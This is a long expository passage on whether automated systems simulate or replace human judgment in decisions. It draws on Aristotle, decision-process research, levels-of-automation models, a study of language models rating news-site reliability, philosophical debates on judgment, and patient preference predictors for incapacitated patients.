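# Whether automated decision-making sidelines human deliberation: simulating judgment and replacing it

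## Deliberation, judgment and where a system enters a decision

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions or do part of the work of making them. Sometimes no person takes part, as when a payment network blocks a card. In other cases a person still signs off, after a system has sorted the options, rated them or written an answer. For example, a recruiter reads the applications that a program selected, a loan officer sees a credit score beside a name, and a civil servant edits a letter that a language model wrote. All three have the authority to decide, but whether they still deliberate is a separate question. Answering it requires carefully defining terms that people often use loosely.

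Suppose a panel must award one fellowship, and 100 people have applied. The panel can read all 100 files and argue about them. It can also use a system to shortlist applicants, score each one, or write the reasons issued with the decision. In every case, the panel signs the award.

### What it is to deliberate

In *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BC), Aristotle argues that people deliberate about things that are in their own power and do not always turn out the same way. This excludes eternal truths, such as the fact that the side and diagonal of a square share no common measure, as well as solstices, droughts and the luck of finding treasure. It also excludes many human affairs, since no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. Aristotle gives medical treatment and money-making as examples of what people do deliberate about. He adds that people deliberate more where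 there is more doubt, as in navigation compared with gymnastics, because navigators have worked out their art less exactly.

On his account, a person reasons backwards from a goal. They take the end for granted, ask what would bring it about, and compare the possible means if there are several. They then ask what would bring about the best of those, and continue until they reach something they can do now. If they instead reach an impossibility, such as a plan that needs money when there is none, they give up the search.

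Aristotle also holds that we deliberate only about means, never about ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. This fits a fellowship panel poorly, because panels do argue about what a fellowship is for, including whether it should reward work already done or support someone who has not had the chance to do any. One could rescue the doctrine by calling "support good research" the end and everything else a means, but a broader definition avoids the problem. In *Practical Reason*, their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) describe practical reason as the human capacity for "resolving, through reflection, the question of what one is to do". They consider this reflection practical both because it is about action and because it moves people to act. Their description does not require the ends to be fixed beforehand. They also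 allow that people sometimes reason jointly about what to do together, so a panel can deliberate too.

Deliberation, then, is weighing reasons for and against options one takes to be open, in order to settle what to do. Aristotle's condition is that the options must seem open, so a panel cannot deliberate about an applicant whose file it never saw, however carefully it considers the others. The aim must also be to settle what to do, so a conversation about who deserved the money is not deliberation if it happens after the letters have gone out.

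Deliberation is compatible with taking help. Aristotle remarks that we call in others on important questions because we distrust our own ability to decide. An objection to the panel's system therefore has to be about the kind of help it gives and how the panel uses that help.

### Calculation, judgment and choice

Aristotle holds that we do not deliberate in exact and self-contained sciences such as spelling, because we have no doubt how to write the letters. Averaging three referees' marks likewise requires no deliberation, because anyone who applies the rule correctly gets the same number. Deciding whether the three referees deserve equal weight does require deliberation, since one of them may have supervised the applicant.

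A prediction is not a decision, even when it takes skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a view on which theoretical reasoning also weighs considerations for and against, but in order to work out what to believe. Suppose a system correctly estimates that one applicant will publish more papers than another over the next five years. The panel then has a reason to believe this, but the estimate determines whom to fund only if the fellowship's purpose is to produce papers, and somebody has to have settled that.

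Judgment means reaching a verdict on a particular case where no rule fixes the answer, or the verdict itself. Deliberation depends on judgment because it has to stop somewhere. Aristotle observes that we perceive whether something is bread and whether it has been properly baked, and that if we deliberated about everything, we would never finish. A panel reviewing proposals likewise has to stop at some point and judge that a proposal is original or that a referee exaggerates. Recognizing originality is harder than recognizing bread because it takes a trained reader, but the verdict has the same role in the reasoning.

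People can also make judgments with very little deliberation. In his survey *Decision Theory*, Hansson (1994) reports that Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théorêt, who studied decision processes in the 1970s, listed three ways of choosing between alternatives: intuitive judgment, bargaining and analysis. An experienced panellist who reads one page and knows the answer has made a judgment, but whether she has deliberated depends on whether she weighed anything.

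Aristotle defines choice more narrowly than voluntary action. Children, animals and people acting on the spur of the moment all act voluntarily, but they do not choose in his sense, because a person chooses only what they have decided on after deliberating. He calls choice "deliberate desire of things in our own power". The word is used more loosely in ordinary speech, and even more loosely on official forms, where ticking a box counts as choosing.

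The difficulty with automated decisions lies in the gap between the two senses. A choice is nominal when a person formally makes it but their own reasoning makes no difference to the outcome. A panel's choice is nominal if the system's shortlist holds one name and the panel cannot send it back, or if the panel always approves the top-ranked applicant without opening a file. Such a choice is still not compulsory in Aristotle's sense, because the panellists turn up and sign of their own accord. He reserves the word for cases in which the cause is outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off.

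A panel's agreement with the system does not show that its choice was nominal. The panel may have read the files and chosen the candidate the system ranked first, but been ready to award the fellowship to someone else if its reading had led it to a different conclusion. In that case its reasoning made a difference, though nobody could tell from the result. Conversely, a panel can debate two finalists for an afternoon without affecting the outcome if a rule gives the award to the one with the higher score.

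### The steps of a decision, and three ways in

Hansson traces the division of decisions into stages back to Condorcet, who in 1793 distinguished an open discussion of principles and consequences, a second discussion that reduces opinions to a few alternatives, and a final vote. John Dewey's stages of problem-solving (1910) are feeling a difficulty, defining it, suggesting solutions, evaluating them, and making further observations that lead to acceptance or rejection. In 1960 Herbert Simon, writing about organisations, reduced the scheme to "intelligence" (finding an occasion to decide), "design" (finding courses of action) and "choice".

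None of these lists has a step for giving reasons. That may be because their writers had in mind executives and problem-solvers, who answer for results. A fellowship panel owes its applicants an explanation, and judges and many officials owe one to the people their decisions affect. A list that suits them has six steps: framing the question, finding options, evaluating them, choosing, giving reasons, and revising.

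Decisions follow this order only roughly. Hansson cites Eberhard Witte, whose empirical material from 1972 indicated that people carry out the supposed stages in parallel, because they cannot gather information without also forming and assessing alternatives. Mintzberg and his co-authors likewise found that decision makers returned to earlier stages, for instance to look for new options when none of the existing ones would do. For example, a panellist writing up the reasons for an award may notice that they are weak and go back to the file.

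A **filter** is a system that removes options before a person sees them. It works between finding options and evaluating them, where Mintzberg's scheme has a "screen" routine. In that scheme, decision makers screen out obviously inferior alternatives when they expect more ready-made alternatives than they can examine closely, as a panel with 100 applications might. When a filter does the screening, the panel deliberates only about the five applicants it sees, however thoroughly, and has to trust that the other ninety-five were obviously inferior.

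A **score** is a number, rank or recommendation attached to an option that a person then decides on. It enters at the evaluating step, and the person can still read every file. But it can reflect its designers' answer to the framing question. If they trained the system to predict citations, they have taken a position on what the fellowship rewards, and the panel may never have discussed the point. A score also influences the person deciding, because people tend to follow automated advice and neglect information that contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias.

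A **draft** is an answer, decision or statement of reasons that a system writes for a person to approve or edit. In the fellowship case, it belongs to the step of giving reasons, but its effect depends on when the panel reads it. If the panel has already picked a winner, the draft cannot affect that choice, but it may spare the panel from working out its own reasons, which would have exposed a weak choice. If the panel reads a polished case for one applicant before deciding, the draft enters at the evaluating step and works as a recommendation with supporting arguments.

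The studies in Hansson's survey give some reason to doubt that a system which leaves the final choice to people has left them the main part of the decision. Simon held that executives spend only a small fraction of their time on choice, and in 21 of the 25 decision processes that Mintzberg's group examined, developing options outweighed both identifying the problem and making the final selection. Hansson replies that the choice still makes the whole process a decision, and that it shapes the other steps. Time spent is also a crude measure of influence, and a fellowship panel differs from those organisations because it receives its options as applications and spends most of its effort reading them. The figures do not show that shortlisting matters more than choosing, but they make it hard to treat shortlisting as clerical work.

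### Levels of automation

Engineers faced a version of this problem decades before anyone automated shortlisting. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what people do better and what machines do better. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* reproduces a list of this kind, which assigns inductive reasoning and judgment to people and deductive reasoning to machines. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, considers Fitts's list well out of date because computers have overtaken people at many of the things Fitts said people did better.

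*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) dealt with remote-controlled underwater vehicles, whose operators work cameras and mechanical arms and can hand some of the work to a computer. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter a popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Their scale had ten levels, and Sheridan's 2014 version has nine. The right-hand column below adds what each of the nine would mean for the fellowship.

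| Level | What the computer does | In the fellowship case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The panel reads 100 files |
| 2 | Suggests many alternatives | The system lists every eligible applicant |
| 3 | Puts the alternatives in order of priority | It ranks them |
| 4 | Recommends one | It names a winner |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | It sends the award letter once the panel agrees |
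| 6 | Leaves a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the letter on Friday unless the panel objects |
| 7 | Chooses, acts and always informs the person | It makes the award and tells the panel |
| 8 | Chooses, acts and informs the person on request | The panel finds out if it asks |
| 9 | Chooses, acts and ignores the person | The panel has no part |

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added a second dimension. They divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The fellowship system might collect every referee's letter without human help and turn the files into scores, while the panel alone picks the winner and a secretary posts the award letter. A single level for the whole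 system would not show these differences. They wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, and proposed judging a design mainly by its effects on the people in it: their mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skills.

Neither scheme corresponds exactly to filters, scores and drafts. Level 3 is a filter in the ten-level table of 2000, where the computer narrows the alternatives to a few, but a score in Sheridan's later list, where the computer ranks them. This difference may matter little to an operator who wants one workable way to pick up an object from the seabed, but it determines whether anyone on a panel can still read the file of the applicant in sixtieth place. The four stages also have no place for giving reasons, presumably because operating a remote arm does not require any.

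A more basic limit is that a level doesn't show whether anyone deliberated. *What to Automate* (2013) defines a level as the division of control between the human and the automation, and a person can do the human part of the work with or without thinking. Two panels can both work at level 5, where the panel must approve the system's nominee before the letter goes out, even if one reads the nominee's file against a dozen others and argues for an hour while the other approves the name as the last item before lunch. Nor does a high level prove that nobody deliberated, because a panel might spend a month settling its criteria and then let a system apply them unattended. In that case the panel deliberated at the framing step, before there were any applicants.

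Sheridan describes an aviation accident in which the people formally in charge had lost track of what the automation was doing. In 2013 the crew of Asiana flight 214, descending towards San Francisco, disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed. None of the three pilots noticed the change, and the aircraft hit the seawall short of the runway. According to the accident report, the causes were expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. The parallel with a panel is limited, because the pilots' failure was in noticing a fact, not in weighing reasons. But the case does show that we can infer little about what people are aware of from their place in the control loop.

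Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match observations there. The levels are still a convenient way to say what a system is allowed to do. Sheridan reads the research as favouring some intermediate level between full automation and full human control. The fellowship panel is at an intermediate level whether its system shortlists the applicants, scores them or drafts the reasons, but these arrangements may differ in whether the panel's own weighing of reasons still affects the result.

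## Simulating a judgment and replacing one

A system simulates a judgment when it produces the verdict a human judge would reach, or imitates the reasoning that would lead there. It replaces a judgment when its output settles what a person's judgment would otherwise have settled. We can investigate simulation by comparing the system's verdicts and reasoning with a person's, and replacement by asking whether a different judgment by the person would have changed the result.

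### Four combinations

Suppose the fellowship panel has chosen its winner and posted the letter. Out of curiosity, a panellist then asks a language model whom it would have picked, and it names the same applicant for much the same reasons. The model has simulated the panel's judgment but has not replaced it, because the panel had already decided. If the panel had read the model's answer before posting the letter, the answer would have been a recommendation and might have affected the decision.

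When a university has a language model grade essays and records the marks without any teacher reading the essays, the model both simulates a teacher's judgment and replaces it. It imitates what a teacher does, and its mark becomes the student's official mark.

A fixed credit cut-off replaces a judgment without simulating one. A lender that refuses everyone with a score below 600 replaces a loan officer's decision with a comparison of two numbers. That comparison does not resemble what the officer might do, such as asking a borrower why she missed three payments in the year of her divorce. Whoever chose 600 rather than 580 used judgment, but knew nothing about this borrower.

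A weather map neither simulates a judgment nor replaces one. It shows rain on Saturday, and the farmer decides whether to cut the hay. A computer may have produced the map by simulating the atmosphere, but it did not simulate the farmer's judgment.

| | Settles the matter | Leaves the matter to a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Resembles a human judgment** | Unreviewed essay grading by a language model | A machine opinion read after one's own decision |
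| **Does not resemble one** | A fixed credit cut-off | A weather map |

These classifications depend on whose judgment is meant. The weather model doesn't replace the farmer's judgment, but it may have replaced that of a forecaster who used to draw the map by hand. The classifications also depend on what would have happened without the system. A payment network that blocks a card within a second usually replaces nobody's judgment of that purchase, because no clerk would have looked at it. A system can also replace the judgment of a panel that still signs the decision, if the panel's choice is merely nominal.

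Whether a system simulates a judgment is a separate question from whether it replaces one. Even if a model grades like a teacher, the case for letting it do the grading needs a further premise, for instance that a teacher's reading of an essay has no value beyond the mark. A system that can't really judge can also take over from people who can, as the credit cut-off did without resembling a loan officer at all.

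Authors distinguish simulating a judgment from replacing one in different ways, and there seems to be no standard distinction. Babushkina, a philosopher at the University of Twente, combines the two in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, where she describes AI as a technology whose direct aim is to "simulate and substitute" elements of human cognition. In *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum treat one as a cause of the other, fearing that people who mistake a machine's calculation for judgment will eventually let calculation replace judgment. The philosopher John Searle contrasts simulation with duplication, so for him calling something a simulation implies that the real thing is absent. This report uses the word without that implication, because it is disputed whether a simulated judgment is also a real one.

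### Matching verdicts and matching reasoning

An automated judgment can resemble a human one in its verdict or in its reasoning, and the verdict is much easier to check. Babushkina gives an example in which the verdicts usually match but the reasoning doesn't. You are deciding whether to adopt an animal you cannot see, and a system estimates from a photograph how likely it is to be a dog rather than a wolf. The system's advertised success rate is high, but every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow, and it uses the snow to identify wolves. Its verdicts will match a zoologist's as long as new photographs follow the same pattern. If the animal is a wolf photographed in a meadow, the system may classify it as a dog, and you may take it home to your family.

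So even a person who cares only about correct verdicts has a reason to care about how the system reaches them. Past agreement is a good guide to the next case if the system responds to the features that matter, and a poor one if it responds to something that happened to accompany them. A fellowship system could reproduce ten years of awards because it picks up signs of original work, or because it picks up the names of four universities. On past files the two might be impossible to tell apart. They would separate when a brilliant applicant came along from a college nobody on the panel had heard of. (Systems that imitate one particular person have the same problem, with complications of their own.)

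### Language models as judges of news sites

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, looked for this kind of gap in language models. They used the reliability of news outlets as a test case because professional raters already assess outlets by explicit criteria. One rater, NewsGuard, considers editorial standards, transparency and factual accuracy. The researchers downloaded the homepages of English-language outlets and gave the text to six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, and DeepSeek V3. The prompt asked whether each site was reliable but did not define "reliable". All six models returned usable answers for 2,286 sites, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

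On the unreliable sites, the models agreed with NewsGuard 85 to 97% of the time, depending on the model. They agreed less often on the reliable sites. Llama 4 Maverick called 35% of these unreliable, and GPT-4o mini 32%. The models also made this mistake more often with right-leaning outlets than with centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues doubt that this reflects a partisan preference. They think it more likely that extremist rhetoric and misinformation occur together in the training data, so that the models mark down legitimate conservative journalism that shares some of the vocabulary.

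A second set of expert ratings, from Media Bias/Fact Check, covered 916 of the sites and included a medium-credibility category. The models were often more than 90% accurate on outlets with low or high credibility. They disagreed with the experts and with each other on the medium ones, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick classified about three quarters of those as unreliable. If people need judgment where no rule fixes the answer, the models matched the experts best on the outlets that required the least judgment.

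For evidence of how the models reached these verdicts, the researchers asked each model for keywords explaining its rating and for the words on the homepage that had determined it. Explanations for reliable sites often mentioned neutrality, transparency and factual reporting, while the decisive words for unreliable sites included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Keywords that only summarised a site's content overlapped heavily between the two groups, which suggests that reliable and unreliable outlets cover similar topics but present them differently.

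They also took the homepage away and gave the models only the web address. The measure here was the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of sites placed in a class that belong there) with recall *R* (the share of the class that the model finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.86 with the page and 0.78 with only the address, while GPT scored 0.79 with the page and 0.77 with only the address. The models could evidently do much of the task without reading anything the outlet had published.

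The second half of the paper compares a model with people. Loru and colleagues built a chain of agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a later model, and had it follow a fixed procedure. One agent chose five of six criteria and ranked them, and others fetched the homepage and up to two articles. Five agents then each scored the outlet on one criterion, and the last gave the verdict. Fifty volunteers without training in credibility assessment followed the same steps for Italian news sites, and 27 sites allowed a direct comparison.

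The agents identified every unreliable site but were less accurate on the reliable ones. The volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents classified as unreliable 77% of the sites that the volunteers considered reliable. Both groups put factual accuracy first among the criteria. The agents also consistently ranked transparency about ownership in their top three, as a professional fact-checker might, while the volunteers rarely chose it and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

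Loru and colleagues conclude that the models may rely on word associations and statistical expectations where an expert would apply standards to evidence. They call the resulting danger "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification.

### How far the inference holds

The keywords are weak support for this conclusion, and Loru and colleagues call them indirect evidence. A model that writes "lack of transparency" beside a verdict has produced a plausible explanation, but it could have done so whatever had led to the verdict. Moser and colleagues point out that people, too, often justify a decision only after making it. We may therefore learn little from a fellowship panel's official reasons about what swayed the panel.

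The address-only test is better evidence because it changes what the model receives and measures the effect on the verdict. It shows that a model can often do without the page, but the model may still use the page when it has one, and Gemini did improve with it. That improvement may be larger than it looks, because the sites were split almost evenly and labelling all of them reliable would already give an F1 score of about 0.68 for the reliable class.

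Judging an outlet by its name is not clearly a fault either. A media scholar who saw only the address of a famous newspaper would also call it reliable, with good reason, because a reputation summarises many earlier checks. It would be a fault to keep relying on the reputation when the evidence had changed. One could test for this by putting a conspiracy site's text under a respected newspaper's address, and the reverse, and seeing whether the verdict followed the text or the address.

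The paper concludes more from its comparison with people than the comparison supports. Loru and colleagues take the volunteers' ranking of factual accuracy first as a likely sign of deliberate reasoning about content, but they attribute the same choice by the agents to patterns learned in training. The experiment did not measure what produced this ranking in either group. The volunteers had 15 to 20 minutes to choose criteria and evaluate six sites, which left at most about three minutes per site. They were also not the experts whose judgment the models had matched. The study therefore compares experts' verdicts with models' verdicts, and novices' criteria with a model's criteria, but it does not compare an expert's reasoning with a model's.

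All the models have since been superseded, so their error rates do not describe current models. None of the six in the main test was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Newer models may match the experts more closely, but closer agreement would not by itself show whether they also reason more like the experts.

Loru and colleagues measured how models simulate judgment, but their warning about epistemia concerns the replacement of judgment. Epistemia occurs when a reader accepts a plausible answer without checking it, and nobody in the study was relying on a model's rating to decide what to trust. The warning may well be justified, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments on people who use such answers.

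Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make a stronger claim that does not rest on any one set of models. A language model, as they describe it, takes the words so far, *c* = (*w*₁, …, *w*ₜ), assigns a probability *P*(*w* | *c*) to every item *w* in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. They picture this as a random walk on a graph of words. In their view, what looks like a conclusion is only the point where the walk stopped, and larger models refine the probabilities without changing the kind of process.

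The description is accurate, but it covers only how the words come out, not how the system calculates their probabilities. Suppose a model reads a long proof and correctly puts almost all the probability for its next word on "invalid". If it is as accurate on a thousand unfamiliar proofs, something in the calculation of *P* distinguishes good proofs from bad ones. It might be a crude cue like the snow, or it might track the logic. The output could be called a random walk in either case, so the description doesn't help us tell which is true.

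They also list seven points at which human and machine judgment differ: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own errors) and value. Some of their examples are predictions about mistakes. They suggest, for instance, that a model that reads only a transcript may treat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark. Such predictions can be tested and can go out of date. Models now detect sarcasm better, they acknowledge, though still unreliably. Motivation and value are different, because a system might lack both and still get every answer right, and whether it would then be judging is a philosophical question.

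### The case that machines calculate and do not judge

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that deciding and choosing are different activities. Deciding is computational, and a programmer can in principle write it down, but choosing depends on judgment, which is not calculation. In his terms, applying the credit cut-off to the borrower is a decision, but no one makes a choice. Aristotle similarly reserved "choice" for what a person settles on after deliberating.

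Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher with a background in computing, made a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what present-day computers do "reckoning". They manipulate representations, sometimes with enormous power, but have no commitment to whether those representations match the world. Smith defines judgment as dispassionate deliberation that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and fits the situation. It requires thinking about the world itself, distinguishing things from representations of them and the actual from the possible and the impossible, and caring about these differences because something is at stake.

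In the fellowship example, a panellist reads a glowing reference, remembers that the referee and the applicant had fallen out, and wonders whether somebody forged the letter. She can set the file aside because she is judging a person, and the file is only evidence. On Smith's account, a reckoning system has no commitment to anything beyond the file. It might flag the letter as statistically odd, but it would not matter to the system whether the applicant had forged the letter or was the victim of a forgery.

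Smith leaves open whether machines could ever judge, but he holds that no current approach to AI comes close. Until one does, he thinks people should use these systems only where they are prepared to take responsibility for every step and every piece of data. He fears that people will assign machines tasks that call for judgment. He also fears that people will be so impressed by reckoning that they come to expect nothing more from each other.

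Moser and colleagues apply the distinction between reckoning and judgment to organisations and governments. They say judgment requires imagination, reflection and empathy, and includes working out which values are relevant. Reckoning takes its values as given in advance and its data as facts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they write, people in some countries kept questioning the data behind the models and weighing the social and economic harm each measure could do. In other countries, figures such as the reproduction number and hospital capacity determined the measures. Human governments were in charge in both groups of countries, so reckoning is not confined to machines.

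In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) makes an argument about understanding that would also apply to judgment. He imagines himself in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he produces replies so good that they take him for a Chinese speaker, though he understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer running a program likewise has only rules for manipulating symbols by their shape. If judging an essay requires understanding what it says, then running a program isn't enough to judge one, however well the program's marks agree with a teacher's.

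Searle argues that equating a good enough simulation of understanding with understanding itself confuses simulation with duplication. Nobody expects a computer model of a rainstorm to leave them wet, and he sees no reason to treat cognition differently. In the abstract of *Minds, brains, and programs*, he holds that only a machine could think, and that it must be a brain or have causal powers equivalent to a brain's. He denies that running a program is enough for thinking.

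Searle's objection differs in kind from the argument Loru and colleagues make. Even if their models judged news sites by crude associations, a better model might not. Searle's objection would still apply to a model that matched the experts on every site.

### What would be missing?

The opposing view, functionalism, holds that what makes something a mental state is its role: what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what it leads to. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university teaching notes, says this implies the claim Searle attacked, that a computer running a sophisticated enough program would have genuine mental states just by running it. A functionalist can ask Smith and Searle what is missing from a system whose verdicts match a good judge's across all relevant cases.

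Whether a system meets this standard depends on what counts as "all relevant cases". The wolf detector fails because photographs without snow are relevant. To pass, a news rater would have to change its verdict when an outlet changed hands and began inventing stories. A grader would have to answer a student's complaint and correct the mark if the complaint was right. Functionalists can therefore accept everything Loru and colleagues found and conclude that the tested models did not match well enough.

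One reply is that matching verdicts would not be enough even by functionalist standards. An impossibly large table could list the correct mark for every essay anyone could write. Looking up marks in it would reproduce a perfect teacher's verdicts without evaluating anything. Most functionalists would accept this, because their theory concerns how a system's internal states interact as well as what it outputs. They therefore also need evidence about those internal interactions, which verdicts alone can't provide.

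A more practical reply is that nobody tests every relevant case. People test some and extrapolate to the rest, and the extrapolation is only as safe as their grounds for thinking that the system responds to the right features. For any real system, then, people know only that the verdicts have matched so far, although this does not show that a perfect match would lack anything.

Smith answers instead that the commitment is missing. A judge with something at stake can stand behind a verdict and be held to it. If this is a point about whether the simulation is like judgment, the functionalist will ask how such a commitment would show itself and add the answer to the list of relevant cases. It seems more persuasive as a point about replacement. A student who fails can demand an explanation from the teacher, who answers for the mark. If nobody answers for it, the student has lost something even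 if the mark was right. One can accept that without deciding whether the model understood the essay.

Another objection is that few humans meet the ideal. A panellist on her sixtieth file may be matching phrases to a checklist. The volunteers who rated Italian news sites relied partly on writing style, and their verdicts did not predict NewsGuard's. If judgment requires everything on Smith's list, many of the human decisions that machines might take over were never judgments, and automating them loses less than it seems to.

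The standard has also changed over time. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people admired feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, and Condorcet considered calculation the foundation of all intellectual operations. Once machines could calculate, people commonly dismissed calculation as mindless. Some respectable theories also imply that the contrast between calculation and judgment was never sound. Hobbes defined reason as "nothing but reckoning", and utilitarians hold that the right act is whichever one produces the most good, which a powerful calculator might identify better than a person inclined to favour friends.

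Smith concedes that people often fall short of the norm, but replies that their complaints about poor public debate show they still recognise it. That is a fair defence of the ideal, since widespread dishonesty doesn't refute the ideal of honesty either. It is a weaker defence of keeping a person in charge of a particular decision. For that, we would want to know how often the people involved exercise the judgment they are capable of, and how bad the results are when they don't, compared with the system's failures. We can't get those figures from Smith's definition or Searle's room.

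### Markus Gabriel's change of mind

Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at Bonn, used to agree with Searle on this question, but he now attributes those opinions to "the previous Markus". According to Jelinek, in *Can AI Scale Ethics?*, Gabriel held that a model of thinking is not thinking, just as a map is not the territory, and that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet.

He has explicitly withdrawn them. In *Die Superintelligenz ist schon hier*, an interview with the Swiss news site Watson, he calls the debate about simulation and reality fundamentally flawed, though he long took part in it himself, and says that the simulation of thinking *is* thinking. Das Goetheanum's *We do not know* reports that he told an audience at a philosophy festival in Cologne much the same. He said that pointing at a beach on a map is not relaxing, but that AI is different, and "These things think."

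His reason is that some simulations are instances of what they simulate. Jelinek's example is a model aircraft, which is still an aircraft. Gabriel's own example in Watson is Magritte's painting of a pipe with the sentence "This is not a pipe" beneath it. The sentence is made of paint, but it is a real sentence. Arithmetic is as good a comparison as Searle's rainstorm, and a computer that simulates adding two numbers has added them. The dispute is over whether judging is more like raining or more like adding, and neither example settles that.

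Gabriel also argues that the distinction between simulation and reality makes no sense for thinking and speaking, so if he can no longer tell whether a system thinks as we do or in some other way, this is not merely a limit on what he can detect. This seems hasty, because someone who saw only the wolf detector's successes could not have told it from a zoologist, even though there was a real difference between them. If he means that no possible test would reveal a difference, he is raising the functionalist's question, and the same replies apply.

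The withdrawal covers thinking but not consciousness. In 2021 Gabriel argued that robots could not be conscious, and in Watson he still doubts that today's chatbots will become conscious, though he now allows that some unexplained leap might one day produce a conscious system. In the Gulbenkian Foundation's *Subjectivity is as real as the moon and the Lisbon earthquake* (2026), he goes further than a functionalist needs to and agrees that AI already develops subjectivities of its own, which he describes as human subjectivity distributed across large networks.

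He is much more cautious about replacing judgment. In Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Interview mit Markus Gabriel*, he says that a common AI system makes better moral value judgments than many people do, and that it would be wrong to stop people from building machines that could improve ours. But he would only consult an AI on political decisions, never leave them to it. He thinks such systems may assist with ethical decisions about how people want to live but may not take them over.

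## Predicting what a particular person would choose

Loru and colleagues tested language models on news sites by comparing their answers with professional ratings. A stricter kind of simulation has to give one particular person's answer, even where that person is eccentric or mistaken. Doctors have reason to want such a model because they often need a decision from a patient who can no longer make one.

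### Substituted judgment

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who has a cardiac arrest at home and suffers a severe brain injury. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no advance directive (a document recording what treatment a person would want), and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have chosen.

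In many countries, the person who decides for S, called a surrogate, must apply the standard of substituted judgment. He has to choose what S would choose if she could, rather than what he thinks best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into two parts. The first is the counterfactual question of what the patient would decide in these circumstances if she had the capacity. The second is the normative claim that the ethical choice is the one that matches the answer. A predictor can help answer the question, but it cannot show that the claim is true.

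The main alternative is the best-interests standard, which *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes as choosing the option that best promotes the patient's overall well-being. This standard often doesn't determine which option to choose, because, as *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out, in many cases no option is medically superior and the choice depends on how this patient would weigh the risks and outcomes.

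Surrogates are not very good at predicting what a patient would choose. *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, a trade-press report on a review of the research, describes 151 scenarios that researchers put to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patient's preference correctly 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Earp and colleagues say that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically indicated, which is when the patient's own view matters most.

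### From the average patient to this one

Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, worked out how to build a patient preference predictor, or PPP. Researchers would survey a representative sample of adults about their circumstances, health, values and experience of medical care. They would then ask each person about 10 to 20 imagined situations. Each would specify how impaired the person was, how burdensome and risky the treatment would be, how likely each possible outcome was and how long it would last. A statistical model would relate people's characteristics to their answers.

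Rid and Wendler's example is a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. The patient preference predictor (PPP) would estimate how likely she was to want treatment. Her doctors and family would consider the estimate together, but only if both her wishes and her medical interests were unclear.

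In 2014, nobody had built a patient preference predictor, so the evidence was indirect. In one study of 401 people, predictions based on the average person's preferences matched what patients wanted as accurately as the predictions of their chosen surrogates. Rid and Wendler inferred that adding a patient's age, sex and other characteristics would make the predictions better than a surrogate's. This was a reasonable hypothesis at the time, though later work with language models suggests that adding facts about a person can improve predictions less than expected.

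Critics objected to the kind of evidence the PPP would use. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* gives one version of the objection, that medical decisions should follow the individual patient's values and not correlations with race, age or socioeconomic status. Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a *personalised* patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model further trained on material by or about one patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. The PPP might show that most young women like S would refuse tube feeding, while S's own writing might lead the P4 to predict that she would want it to continue.

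The P4 would also estimate how strong and certain her preferences were, and how she would want others to make the decision. Earp and colleagues said they knew of no one who had developed or tested such a system. They were optimistic because language models could predict people's film ratings and survey answers, but they admitted that it is "no small leap" from film ratings to life-or-death decisions.

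### How well models predict individuals

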